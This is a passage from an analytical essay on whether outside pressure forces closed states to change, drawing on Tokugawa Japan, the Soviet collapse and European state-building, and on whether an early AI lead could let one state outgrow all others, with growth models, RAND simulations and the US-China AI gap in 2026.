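Meeting a demand can also be dangerous because of what it makes possible later. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small islands from Finland, apparently to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to make a believable promise of restraint may have contributed to a war neither side wanted. Disarmament and inspection raise the same fear. A ruler who lets foreign engineers examine the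 AI systems that run the police might be giving them the means to take over the country.

Changes of doctrine are also unusually easy to fake. A ruler with complete records of the old society could announce a new religion, rewrite the schoolbooks, and restore the old ones once the danger had passed. A rival that knew this would probably prefer to take land, which it could hold with its own troops. It might still insist on a new regime if it believed the existing one would attack as soon as it was strong enough. Replacing that regime with one that didn't want war could solve this commitment problem, which no amount of tribute would.

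In other cases a ruler could often pay to keep society as it is. Suppose changing the official religion is worth 15 to the foreign state, while keeping it is worth 40 to the ruler. The ruler can offer 20 in tribute instead, and both will be better off than if the religion changed. A threat would then change the religion only if the foreign state wanted the change more than the ruler minded it, or if the ruler had run out of other things to offer.

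A ruler whose country keeps getting weaker will eventually have too little left to pay for control at home. If states A and B are dividing resources worth 100, A has a 95% chance of winning a war, and war would cost each side 10, then A expects 85 from fighting. A won't settle for less than that, so B can keep at most 15. If B's system of surveillance and control costs 20 to run, its ruler has to dismantle part of it or fight a war with a 1 in 20 chance of winning.

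## What history shows about closed and controlled states under outside pressure

No past state has had full internal control, so history can't show how such a state would fare among armed rivals. Every ruler has relied on people who grew old, had their own aims and sometimes disobeyed. 80,000 Hours concludes in an article on stable totalitarianism that no totalitarian regime has come close to making itself permanent. We can still use history to test whether outside pressure makes closed states reform, whether states that refuse to reform disappear, and whether rulers under threat change their aims or only reform their armies.

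In real cases, outside pressure also acts alongside internal causes of change that full control would remove. For example, if a regime falls after a foreign threat, but only because its generals changed sides, a regime with perfectly loyal generals might have survived the same threat.

### Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, a family of military rulers, governed Japan from 1603 to 1868. In the 1630s they banned Japanese people from leaving the country and expelled the Portuguese, whom they blamed for spreading Christianity. From 1641 they admitted no Europeans except Dutch traders, whom they confined to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour.

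Japan's closure was never complete. Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki alongside the Dutch, and domains on the edges of the country dealt with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people in the north. Ronald Toby's *State and Diplomacy in Early Modern Japan* (1984) helped persuade historians that the shogunate had managed foreign contact rather than trying to end it. The shogunate required the Dutch to report regularly on foreign events, so it knew that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42.

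Japan kept its guns under the Tokugawa but nearly stopped improving them. Later historians have corrected the well-known story that it gave them up, which Noel Perrin made popular in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) and *AGI and Lock-in* repeats. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes how farmers routinely used guns against wild boar and deer, and how the authorities tried to register and license them. Lords also kept guns in their armouries. Japan fought no major war between 1638 and the 1860s, and most of its guns in 1853 were still matchlocks, fired by a burning cord, as they had been in 1600.

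In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and a letter demanding that Japan open relations. He returned with a larger fleet early in 1854, and the shogunate agreed to let American ships take on supplies at two ports. In 1858 it signed broader treaties with the United States, Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands. These "unequal treaties" opened more ports to trade, limited the tariffs Japan could charge, and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts. Japan did not regain full control of its tariffs until 1911. It made all these concessions without a war, as one would expect from Fearon's bargaining model when one side is much stronger.

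The shogunate adapted quickly. It lifted its ban on building large ships in 1853, opened a naval school with Dutch instructors in 1855, and brought in French officers to train its army in 1867. But in January 1868 a coalition led by the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū declared that power had returned to the emperor, and then beat the shogun's forces in a civil war. The new government abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873, and ended the samurai's hereditary stipends in 1876.

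The foreign threat explains the timing of these changes and much of their content. It also humiliated the shogun, whose full title meant roughly "barbarian-subduing general". At first, many samurai in Satsuma and Chōshū wanted to drive the foreigners out. After the British navy bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863 and ships from four countries destroyed Chōshū's coastal forts in 1864, leaders in both domains concluded that they needed Western weapons before they could do so.

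But the shogunate had been in trouble before Perry arrived. Famine in the 1830s led to riots, a former police official led an uprising in Osaka in 1837, and reforms in the early 1840s failed. Satsuma and Chōshū had fought on the losing side when the Tokugawa won power, and still had their own soldiers and treasuries. The shogun's opponents could appeal to the emperor in Kyoto as a rival source of authority. In 1858 the lords quarrelled over who should succeed a childless shogun.

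Japan is good evidence that a threat can make a closed state change its army, economy and laws. The reformers were mostly samurai, and they abolished the privileges of their own class because a conscript army and a national tax system would make Japan stronger. Japan is weaker evidence that a threat removes rulers, because the shogun's own subjects overthrew the shogunate. A shogun with full internal control might have bought steamships, signed the treaties and stayed in power.

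### Why the Soviet Union gave way

The Soviet Union cut back its armed forces, gave up its hold on Eastern Europe, and broke up in 1991, though nobody had invaded it or come close to doing so in the 1980s. Scholars disagree about how much of this came from the strain of competing with the West and how much from new ideas and leaders.

Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that the strain on the Soviet Union was far greater than earlier accounts had assumed. Soviet growth slowed steadily after 1960 and worsened suddenly in the mid-1970s. Over the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, the US economy grew about one percentage point faster per year than the Soviet one, which adds up to a difference of only about a tenth. But the Soviet economy had never been more than 57% as large as the American one, even by a CIA estimate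 that many economists thought too generous. The Soviet government was already spending 15–20% of output on defence, so it had little room to make up for a smaller economy by taxing it more heavily.

The technological gap was also growing. In 1987 the Soviet Union produced 51,000 personal computers and the United States produced nearly 8.7 million. Soviet officers expected the next generation of American weapons to depend on electronics that Soviet factories could not make. Gorbachev told the Politburo in October 1986 that the country would lose another round of the arms race, because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

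Brooks and Wohlforth tried to separate the effects of economic pressure and new ideas by looking at officials who disliked Gorbachev's ideas but saw the same economic trends. If new ideas had been the main cause of the Soviet retreat, these officials should have had a serious alternative to it, but few did. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister who took part in the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, said years later that the country had lacked the power to oppose all the NATO states together. Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary for the defence industry, had argued that the military took less than 12% of output, against Gorbachev's figure of 20%, but later conceded that it might have been 15%. These admissions are more credible because people who blame Gorbachev for the collapse have a motive to claim that the rivalry could have continued.

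In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English replied that Brooks and Wohlforth had favoured material causes and neglected others, particularly the influence of reformist "new thinkers". The two sides are partly explaining different things. Brooks and Wohlforth set out to explain why Soviet leaders cut commitments abroad and opened up to the world economy, and they say they cannot account for every decision. A need to save money does not explain why Gorbachev held contested elections in 1989. China's leaders also began to reform a weak economy in the late 1970s, but they sent the army against protesters in 1989, and their party still rules.

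Competition therefore explains why Soviet leaders had to change something. Whether the change would end the party's rule depended much more on who was in charge, a kind of cause that full internal control would eliminate.

Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that any proper explanation of the collapse must make nuclear weapons central. Brooks and Wohlforth give them a smaller role, saying that the security they provided made it easier for many officials to accept retreat. A Soviet government that feared invasion might have held on to Eastern Europe as a buffer. If so, the country was able to change partly because it was safe from attack, which is nearly the opposite of Karnofsky's argument that the possibility of attack keeps societies changing.

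### Caplan's dilemma for totalitarian rulers

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (ed. Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Bryan Caplan argues that economic failure had little to do with the end of totalitarian rule. He notes that Stalin and Mao were most secure while they were starving millions of people, and that conditions were comparatively good by the time reform began. He thinks totalitarianism ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

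In the Soviet Union and China, the changes followed the deaths of leaders. After Stalin died in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev won the struggle to succeed him, released most of the slave labourers and denounced Stalin's crimes, which demoralised loyal party members. Khrushchev's colleagues later replaced him with men who silenced public discussion of the party's mistakes. But as the leadership aged, it became hard to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead the party, and in 1985 the job went to Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. In China, Deng Xiaoping moved towards free markets within a few years of Mao's death in 1976.

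Caplan argues that the new leaders were more moderate because senior officials had often been able to compare their own country with freer and richer ones. A regime could prevent such comparisons by shutting itself off, as Communist Albania did. But totalitarian states have trouble inventing things, so a regime that stopped borrowing foreign ideas would keep falling behind until its free neighbours could remove it at little risk to themselves.

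In this argument, rivalry works indirectly, by making it dangerous to avoid foreign contact. A government with full internal control would not have to fear the doubts its officials brought home from abroad, because it could undo them. The only remaining danger would be falling behind, and that depends on how much its control slows growth.

Like Hanson, Caplan thinks a world government could stagnate safely. He thinks a few totalitarian states would be nearly as stable, but that with more countries, one would be more likely to liberalise and make the rest look bad. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more.

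Dictatorships that don't try to remake human nature face a much milder version of the dilemma. Many give their citizens a reasonable standard of living, so foreign travel does little harm to morale. China has traded with the world, sent millions of students abroad and grown rich. Rivalry with richer states clearly changed how China was run, but the same party has stayed in power.

Nazi Germany is an exception, because it had no serious opposition at home and ended through military defeat. Caplan thinks Hitler could have remained dictator for life with the less aggressive foreign policy his generals wanted. He blames the disaster partly on totalitarian control, which makes people afraid to report bad news. Stalin made a similar mistake when he ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. But he built nuclear weapons very quickly by making them the economy's overriding priority.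 Tight control seems to have hurt these states most in judging what their enemies would do, and least where success depended on concentrating resources.

### War and the growth of European states

Judging how often outside pressure works requires looking at more than a few famous regimes. In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2015) examined a whole system of rivals, the European powers between 1500 and about 1800. A great-power war was under way in 95% of the years from 1500 to 1700. Amid these wars, some governments greatly increased their power to tax, while others fell behind or disappeared.

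Their explanation is that war rewards a stronger state only when money decides who wins. Suppose the winner takes both sides' revenue. If each side has an even chance however rich it is, a ruler who raises an extra 10 in taxes can expect to keep only 5, and so has less reason to build up the state than in peacetime. If each ruler's chance of winning equals their share of the combined revenue, the ruler can expect to keep the full 10. In that case, internally united states invest in tax collection, but deeply divided states, where the ruler would have to fight or buy off local lords, may give up trying.

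Expensive fortifications and standing armies made money more important in war. Gennaioli and Voth collected data on 374 battles and found that the richer side won less than half of them before 1650 but usually won afterwards. Money clearly helped over the three centuries as a whole, but the evidence of a sharp change around 1650 is weaker. The estimated effect of money is 0.45 for the early period and 0.62 for the later one, with a wide margin of error around both, and only 38 of the battles used in these estimates took place before 1650.

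States diverged, as the model predicts. England's tax revenue per person rose from 1.5 to 15.5 times the daily urban wage, while the Ottoman Empire's fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Among states with deep internal divisions, the chance of a decline in tax pressure from one fifty-year period to the next rose from 12.5% before 1650 to 33% afterwards. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's to a twentieth. Its nobles could block reform because their assembly required unanimity, and its neighbours divided the country between them from 1772 to 1795.

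Poland fits Hanson's argument in that it could not change and stronger rivals eliminated it, but it was weak because its government had too little control. The most united states did best, and they responded to war by taking more control over taxes, nobles and provinces. A government with full internal control would be more united than any of them. European history therefore supports the claim that states that can't adapt lose to their rivals, but it gives little reason to think that internal control makes a state more likely to lose.

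Hoffman, in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, asks why Europeans developed gunpowder weapons further than anyone else, although the technology came from China. He models war as a tournament in which the winner takes the whole prize and rulers improve their weapons by spending on them. Suppose the prize is worth 100, going to war costs each ruler 10 before any spending on forces, and each ruler's chance of winning equals that ruler's share of the combined forces. Two equal rulers will each spend 25 on forces, and each can expect to gain 15 (50 − 25 − 10). If one ruler has to pay three times as much for the same forces, that ruler can expect only about 6 from fighting after paying for them, which is less than the 10 it costs to go to war. The weaker ruler therefore stays out, the stronger one takes the prize unopposed, and neither has much reason to improve its weapons.

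In Hoffman's model, competition drives progress only when rivals are fairly evenly matched and the prize is worth the effort. Japan fits this pattern. Its armies were among the world's most skilled users of guns in the late sixteenth century, when many lords were fighting each other, and innovation faded once one family had beaten the rest. Hoffman's later book names four conditions for continual improvement: frequent war, heavy military spending, a focus on gunpowder, and few obstacles to copying other people's advances. A review of the book in Insight Turkey, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2017), reports that Hoffman finds all four together only in western Europe, and not in China, Japan, India, the Ottoman Empire or Russia.

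According to H-France's review of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Hoffman argues that weapons kept improving even during Europe's relatively peaceful nineteenth century because rulers had learned to rely on research. It is less clear that military competition transformed the rest of the economy. Another review finds the book's suggested link between that competition and the Industrial Revolution hard to verify, since military spending may have crowded out other investment.

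Newer research on the nineteenth century casts doubt on the idea that war generally builds states. In *The state does not live by warfare alone*, Goenaga, Sabaté and Teorell (2022) compiled data on 251 wars and the public revenues of 27 European and American countries from 1816 to 1913. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for trends that all the countries shared. Having fought a war in the previous five years was associated with an increase in revenue of about a quarter of a percentage point of GDP, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They found similar results for military rivalries, which are closer to the threats in Karnofsky's argument.

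Only rare, very intense wars, such as the American Civil War and the Franco-Prussian War, had a lasting effect on government revenue. Goenaga and colleagues think that the uneven spread of modern armies led rulers to avoid equal opponents and fight weak ones, especially in the colonies. A strong state could win such a war with the money it already had, and a weak one could not raise enough to change the result. Because they measured revenue, their results would not reflect a reform that improved an army without raising more money, and Japan is not among their countries. Still, a century of frequent wars and threats did little to change how much most of these governments collected.

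*Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* lists conditions that other scholars have proposed for rivalry to strengthen states. For example, the state may need to be fairly capable already, or its land may need to be populated densely enough that losing territory would do more harm than fighting for it. In much of Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa, rivalries did not meet such conditions and had little effect on taxation.

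### How outside attack helped unify China

Outside pressure can also reduce the number of rival states. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, note that one government ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 by 1300. They attribute this difference to the direction from which outside threats came.

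China's main danger came from mounted nomads to the north. Small states near the steppe could not afford to defend themselves alone, which favored one large state that could tax the south to pay for armies in the north. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions, and a single capital would have been too far from some of them to respond well. Ko and colleagues estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher chance that China would be unified in the long run. China averaged about 2.5 attacks per decade, which implies a difference of roughly 16 to 21 points compared with no attacks.

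A threat from one side can push several competing states into a single empire, which then has fewer rivals to learn from. This is a problem for the idea that threats keep the world dynamic. Ko and colleagues find that unification spared China wasteful wars between neighbouring states and kept taxes low, but left the whole region exposed when the empire collapsed. They count five wars in China before 1750 that may each have killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe, though all such figures are rough guesses.

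Nomadic or semi-nomadic peoples conquered all of China twice, first the Mongols and then the Manchus, so the threat they posed did not keep the same rulers in power. But the political scientist David Kang says in ChinaTalk's *Asia's Great Power Wars* that remarkably few regime changes came from external invasion, and he treats the Mongol conquest as a rare exception. The Manchu case is mixed, because Chinese rebels had taken Beijing and brought down the Ming emperor before the Manchu armies arrived in 1644.

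The Manchus then kept the imperial bureaucracy and its Confucian examinations, which lasted until 1905. They adopted much of the system they had conquered because it was the best available way to govern a population several hundred times their own. A war can therefore replace a country's rulers and leave its dominant institutions and ideas largely intact, even though selection between states should spread the conqueror's way of doing things.

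### Why states die less often now

In early modern Europe, states regularly took land from each other. Gennaioli and Voth calculate that 42 peace settlements between 1500 and 1780 transferred territory, including overseas colonies, equal to 14% of the earth's land surface. In Tanisha Fazal's data on the period since 1816, the states most at risk of conquest were buffer states, which lie between two rivals, so conquest often eliminated states because of their location.

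Fazal credits a norm against conquest with making violent takeovers of states rare since 1945, but argues that powerful states now tend to replace a hostile regime without eliminating the state. The United States and its allies did this in Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. Under Karnofsky's definition of dynamism, a change in who rules matters more than a change in borders, so lists of states that have ceased to exist understate how much change outside force still causes.

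It is too early to say whether conquest has ended for good. 80,000 Hours cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a reason not to take much comfort from about fifty years with almost no attempts to seize large territories. If wars of conquest came in waves about a century apart, a quiet period of fifty years would not be unusual.

### When threats make a regime stronger

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that some of the most durable dictatorships owe their strength partly to attacks on them early on. A revolutionary government that seizes land, attacks the church or tries to export its revolution makes powerful enemies at home and abroad, and often has to fight them to stay in power. If it survives, the fighting leaves it with a disciplined ruling party, a large and loyal security force, and few independent organisations that could oppose it.

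Foreign troops intervened against the Bolsheviks in the Russian civil war, and the Red Army grew to about five million men by 1920. In Cuba, the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 helped Fidel Castro justify a crackdown on opponents. Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, a year after the Iranian revolution, and during eight years of war the Revolutionary Guards grew from a militia into a second army. Levitsky and Way, with Jean Lachapelle and Adam Casey, had earlier tested the theory in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020) by comparing all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015. Those that came from violent social revolutions lasted unusually long, even through economic disasters and strong foreign pressure.

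The comparison can't fully separate the effect of foreign threats from that of the revolution itself. Revolutionaries who are willing to provoke a war may already be more united than other rulers. An early war also seems to strengthen the revolutionary regimes that survive it, but it destroys others. Romanian troops helped end Hungary's Soviet republic after about four months in 1919, and Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia after less than four years.

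A regime can also tighten its control and transform its country at the same time. In 1931 Stalin warned that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten years or be crushed. His government forced peasants onto collective farms, moved millions of people into industry, and killed or imprisoned people it saw as obstacles. Fear of foreign attack was only one of his motives, but it helped to justify a programme that changed nearly every part of Soviet life while he stayed in power.

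Levitsky and Way expect the unity that comes from early wars to weaken as the founding generation dies. Full internal control would prevent this, because rulers who did not age would keep their memories of the war and their trust in each other. They could also use an old invasion to justify strict control indefinitely.

### Which changes the evidence supports

The best-supported claim is that states under threat change their methods. Japan rebuilt its army and tax system, Soviet leaders cut military spending they could no longer afford, and the more united European states built much stronger governments. None of these changes depended on a popular revolt, so a ruler with full internal control would have had similar reasons to make them. But states adapted mainly when a rival was clearly ahead and they had some chance of catching up. Poland and the Ottoman Empire fell behind for generations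 despite heavy pressure, and ordinary nineteenth-century wars rarely changed how much revenue governments collected.

Competition between states has certainly eliminated many of them, though much less often since 1945. It is harder to show that they were eliminated because they were closed. Geography decided the outcome in many cases, and divided states seem to have suffered more than tightly controlled ones.

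The evidence is weakest for the claim that threats change what rulers want. The goals of Soviet and Chinese leaders did change, but mainly through successors who had seen or heard about richer countries. Foreign armies have also imposed new values, as the Allies did in Germany after 1945, but only after the old rulers had lost all power. There is no good example of a secure ruler who gave up a central belief just because a stronger neighbour demanded it, though kings and parties have often changed their weapons, taxes and allies to protect such beliefs.

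All of this rests on few cases. Caplan notes that the falls of the Communist governments of Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union were so closely connected that they count as about one observation. The cases people study are also not a fair sample. Suppose a hundred closed states face stronger foreigners. Thirty reform and survive. The other seventy refuse, and foreigners conquer fifty of them. Someone who looks only at the fifty survivors will find that thirty reformed, and may conclude that threats usually cause reform, even though only thirty of the hundred threatened states reformed.

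Historians of modernisation have written a great deal about Japan, which survived and became a great power, and this may make successful reform look more common in nineteenth-century Asia than it was. Korea was more tightly closed. It drove off a French expedition in 1866 and an American one in 1871, but signed its first unequal treaty in 1876, with Japan, which annexed it in 1910. Britain conquered Burma in three wars between 1824 and 1885, although King Mindon had tried to modernise it. A study of what happened to every state that was closed in 1800 would give a better idea of how often outside pressure leads to reform, conquest or neither.

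## Could one state outgrow all the others?

A state that developed advanced AI a few months before its rivals might gain a *decisive advantage*, a lead large enough for one state or coalition to dominate everyone else. A few months' lead matters very little in today's economy, but it could matter much more if growth sped up as economies got bigger, unless the states behind copied the leader or stopped it.

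### How a six-month lead could grow

Suppose two states follow the same path of growth, but one is half a year behind. If both grow at 3% a year, the leader's economy is always about 1.5% larger, because that is how much it grows in six months.

Now suppose that growth speeds up as output rises. In a simple version, the amount an economy adds each year is proportional to the square of its output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Output is then inversely proportional to the time left before the formula breaks down by predicting infinite output. The follower reaches that point half a year after the leader, so

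leader's output / follower's output = (time left + lag) / time left

where "time left" is the leader's.

| Time left | Time until the leader's output next doubles | Leader's output compared with the follower's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.1 times |
| Half a year | 3 months | 2 times |
| 0.05 years (18 days) | 9 days | 11 times |

The follower reaches every level of output exactly six months after the leader, as before. The gap in output widens because the leader's output grows so much in those six months. A lead in size has the same effect as a lead in time. If one economy has five years left, an economy 10% smaller has about five and a half.

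No economy can reach infinite output, so growth rates must eventually stop rising. Machines need energy and materials, and a factory takes time to build another factory. Suppose output can't double in less than some minimum time. Once both states are doubling that fast, their growth is exponential again, and the ratio of their outputs stops rising.

| Shortest possible doubling time | Final ratio with a half-year lag |
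| --- | --- |
| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 4 |
| 1 month | 64 |
| 1 week | About 67 million |

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) suggests that, at the limits of technology, an economy might double in weeks. But it forecasts that, soon after AGI arrives, physical capital such as factories and robots will take about a year to double. At that rate, a six-month lead would make the leader only about 40% larger.

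Growth must eventually stop. If both states have similar territory and resources, the follower then reaches the same limit six months after the leader, and the lead disappears. To keep its advantage, the leader has to use it before the follower catches up, either by conquering its rivals or by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Most of the sun's energy is unclaimed, since less than a billionth of it reaches Earth. A state that temporarily produced 90% of the world's output might claim 90% of the energy in the solar system and keep it after the others had caught up technologically. Forethought is less sure that a state with 60% of output could claim much more than 60% of those resources, since others would have good reason to resist.

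### Whether growth would accelerate

A rich country today can build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers to run them. AGI and capable robots would remove this limit. An economy could spend its output on robots, which would produce more output to spend on more robots. Forethought thinks this loop would probably make growth accelerate, though it notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

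Economic history gives some support to both views. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas early doublings probably took thousands of years. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* looks for mathematical patterns in this acceleration, and warns that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is inherently unstable. But *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that nobody knows much about growth rates before modern times. It also finds that a well-known model of accelerating growth may stop predicting acceleration when researchers estimate it from more recent data. Neither can show what would happen if machines replaced workers completely, because that has never happened.

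A state might not need explosive growth to pull far ahead. Assadi points out that industrialisation took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take China or the United States from 15% to 95%. But Britain's output rose about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same gain would take a state from 15% to only about 75%. Reaching 95% would require a relative gain of more than a hundredfold. Britain also didn't rule the world with 15% of its output, and it lost its lead as other countries industrialised.

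A state could also outgrow all the others without fighting a war if they froze their societies and stopped growing. If one state produced 15% of world output and grew at 3% a year while the rest stagnated, it would produce about 77% after a century and 95% after about 160 years.

### Why the leader may need half the world

The growth formula treats each state as a separate economy, but states trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with each other, they would form an economy three times as large as its own. Under the formula, that larger economy would have a third as much time left, so it would outgrow the United States.

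Forethought concludes that a state or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else this way. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. The United States might also reach that share alone if AI raised its share as much as industrialisation raised Britain's. Forethought puts the British increase at eightfold, smaller than Assadi's figure, and calculates that the same increase would give the United States about 70% of world output.

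Even a state with 70% of world output would lose a lot by cutting off trade with the rest. No country can make advanced computer chips alone. The United States would have to replace foreign suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the chips. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have 70% of what remained. It might accept the loss if its economy was doubling every few months, because it would recover within a year. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserved its lead.

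Trade would also spread the technology. An American AI system could design a robot, but most of the world's factories and skilled manual workers are in other countries. AI companies would compete to sell their systems' advice to, say, German manufacturers, who would build the new robots in Germany. Each generation of robots would then build the next one there. To stop this, the American government would have to forbid many of its companies' most profitable sales. Forethought thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks such an effort would most likely come from a US-led bloc trying to outgrow authoritarian countries, but could also come from a small group that had seized power in a coup.

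### What the simulations found

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled whether a temporary lead in AI would fade or grow. The model tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on.

Each gap tends to shrink as the follower copies and invests, but the gaps can also reinforce each other. Better AI leads to wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the AI. When hardware is plentiful, this loop makes the lead grow if

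*β* × *ρ* > *c* × *d*

Here *β* is how strongly wider use improves the AI, *ρ* is how strongly better AI widens its use, and *c* and *d* are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use would otherwise close. If *c* and *d* are both 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. With *β* and *ρ* both at 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades. With both at 0.3, it is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower copies as fast as before.

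In a second loop, the leader earns more, buys more chips, uses more AI and earns more again. A third loop arises if better AI speeds up the leader's own AI research so much that rivals can't copy its advances fast enough to stop its lead in quality from growing.

Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of parameters, giving the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, with the share depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. A gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26% a year faster than the follower. In the remaining runs the lead was growing, but after twenty years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

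The high share of hundredfold leads depends heavily on the assumption about how strongly AI progress feeds itself. Sytsma drew this parameter uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, and any value above zero makes the quality gap widen by itself. About five-eighths of the runs therefore assumed a self-widening gap.

| Does the gap in AI quality feed itself? | Approximate number of runs | Runs that reached a hundredfold gap | Share |
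| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| No | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

If only a tenth of the runs had included self-feeding progress, about 13% of all runs, rather than half, would have reached a hundredfold gap. The simulations are therefore better evidence of what a decisive lead would require than of how likely one is.

The top value of 0.5 is a rough estimate. It assumes that automated research makes AI software improve four times as fast, that half of this improvement matters to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains as a lead after rivals have copied what they can. The last two figures are simplifying assumptions. If only a twentieth of the extra speed remained, the value would be about 0.1. The model also leaves out the possibility that copying gets relatively faster as the gap widens, which Sytsma notes could turn endless divergence into a very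 large but finite gap.

The simulations suggest that a follower should act early. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, then tried to restrict the leader's AI research and hardware supply. When AI progress sped up further AI progress, even the strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases. Without this feedback, it worked in 93%, though that figure comes from only about eighty runs. According to a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, weaker action taken earlier did more than stronger action taken later. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with the feedback and 14.5 without it.

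The model leaves out third countries, which could ally with the follower, sell it chips or buy from both sides. Their presence would change both the follower's policies and its need for them. The model also measures income, but a state with a hundredth of its rival's income might still have nuclear weapons.

### How followers catch up

Copying a technology usually costs less than inventing it. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. With AI, a follower might learn a great deal just from knowing that something works. According to Forethought, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that gave better answers when it had more computing time to reason, the announcement alone made similar systems easier to build. A follower can also use *distillation*, which means training its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Any company that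 sells access to its model gives customers a chance to do this.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that leads in AI erode quickly, mainly because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from much less computing power. A follower with fewer chips can then match what the leader did a year earlier. But the leader can use the same methods to improve its own systems, so they help the follower reach each level of performance without necessarily narrowing the gap.

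Spies can help a state that has fallen behind catch up sooner. Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) expect that secrets would also leak from a similar project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. A thief who copied a finished model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would get the result of years of research at once. Isolating the computers and watching the staff closely would make theft harder, but might drive away the best researchers.

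Copying may not keep up if research becomes very fast. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that people leak and steal secrets at a human pace. If AI made a leader's research run a hundred times faster, a design that took six months to steal would be behind by fifty years of research at today's pace. This is a serious objection to relying on human spies, but it applies less to theft by AI systems, which might also work much faster. A follower that stole a model capable of doing research could also use it to speed up its own research.

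A follower that relied on copying might also struggle to close the last part of the gap. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower in AI research, and assumes that more knowledge leaks when the gap is wider. As the follower gets closer, it has less to copy and must do more of its own research, which takes computing power. A follower that could copy nothing would need about half the leader's computing power to keep pace. In the paper's main calibration, the follower's own research equals what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, so the follower depends almost entirely on copying.

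### The gap between the United States and China in 2026

China's best models were months behind America's in 2026, but sources disagree about whether the gap was closing. In April, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it said another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the best model with publicly available weights when it came out, though still behind the best American models.

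Chinese AI models look close to American ones when their scores are compared. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence figures that put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

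A gap of 3% in test scores and a gap of eight months could both be right. Scores bunch together when the best models answer most of a test correctly, and a small difference in score can take months of work to close. CAISI compared only publicly released models, so its estimate doesn't cover any better unreleased ones.

The gap in chips is probably harder to close than the gap in models. Bloomberg Intelligence's analysts describe American companies as relying on plentiful Nvidia chips, while Chinese companies try to get more from less computing power. A company can copy a training method in weeks, but a new chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, according to Sytsma's figures. If AI research comes to depend mainly on how many AI researchers a country can run, the country with more chips could pull away even after the other matches its best model.

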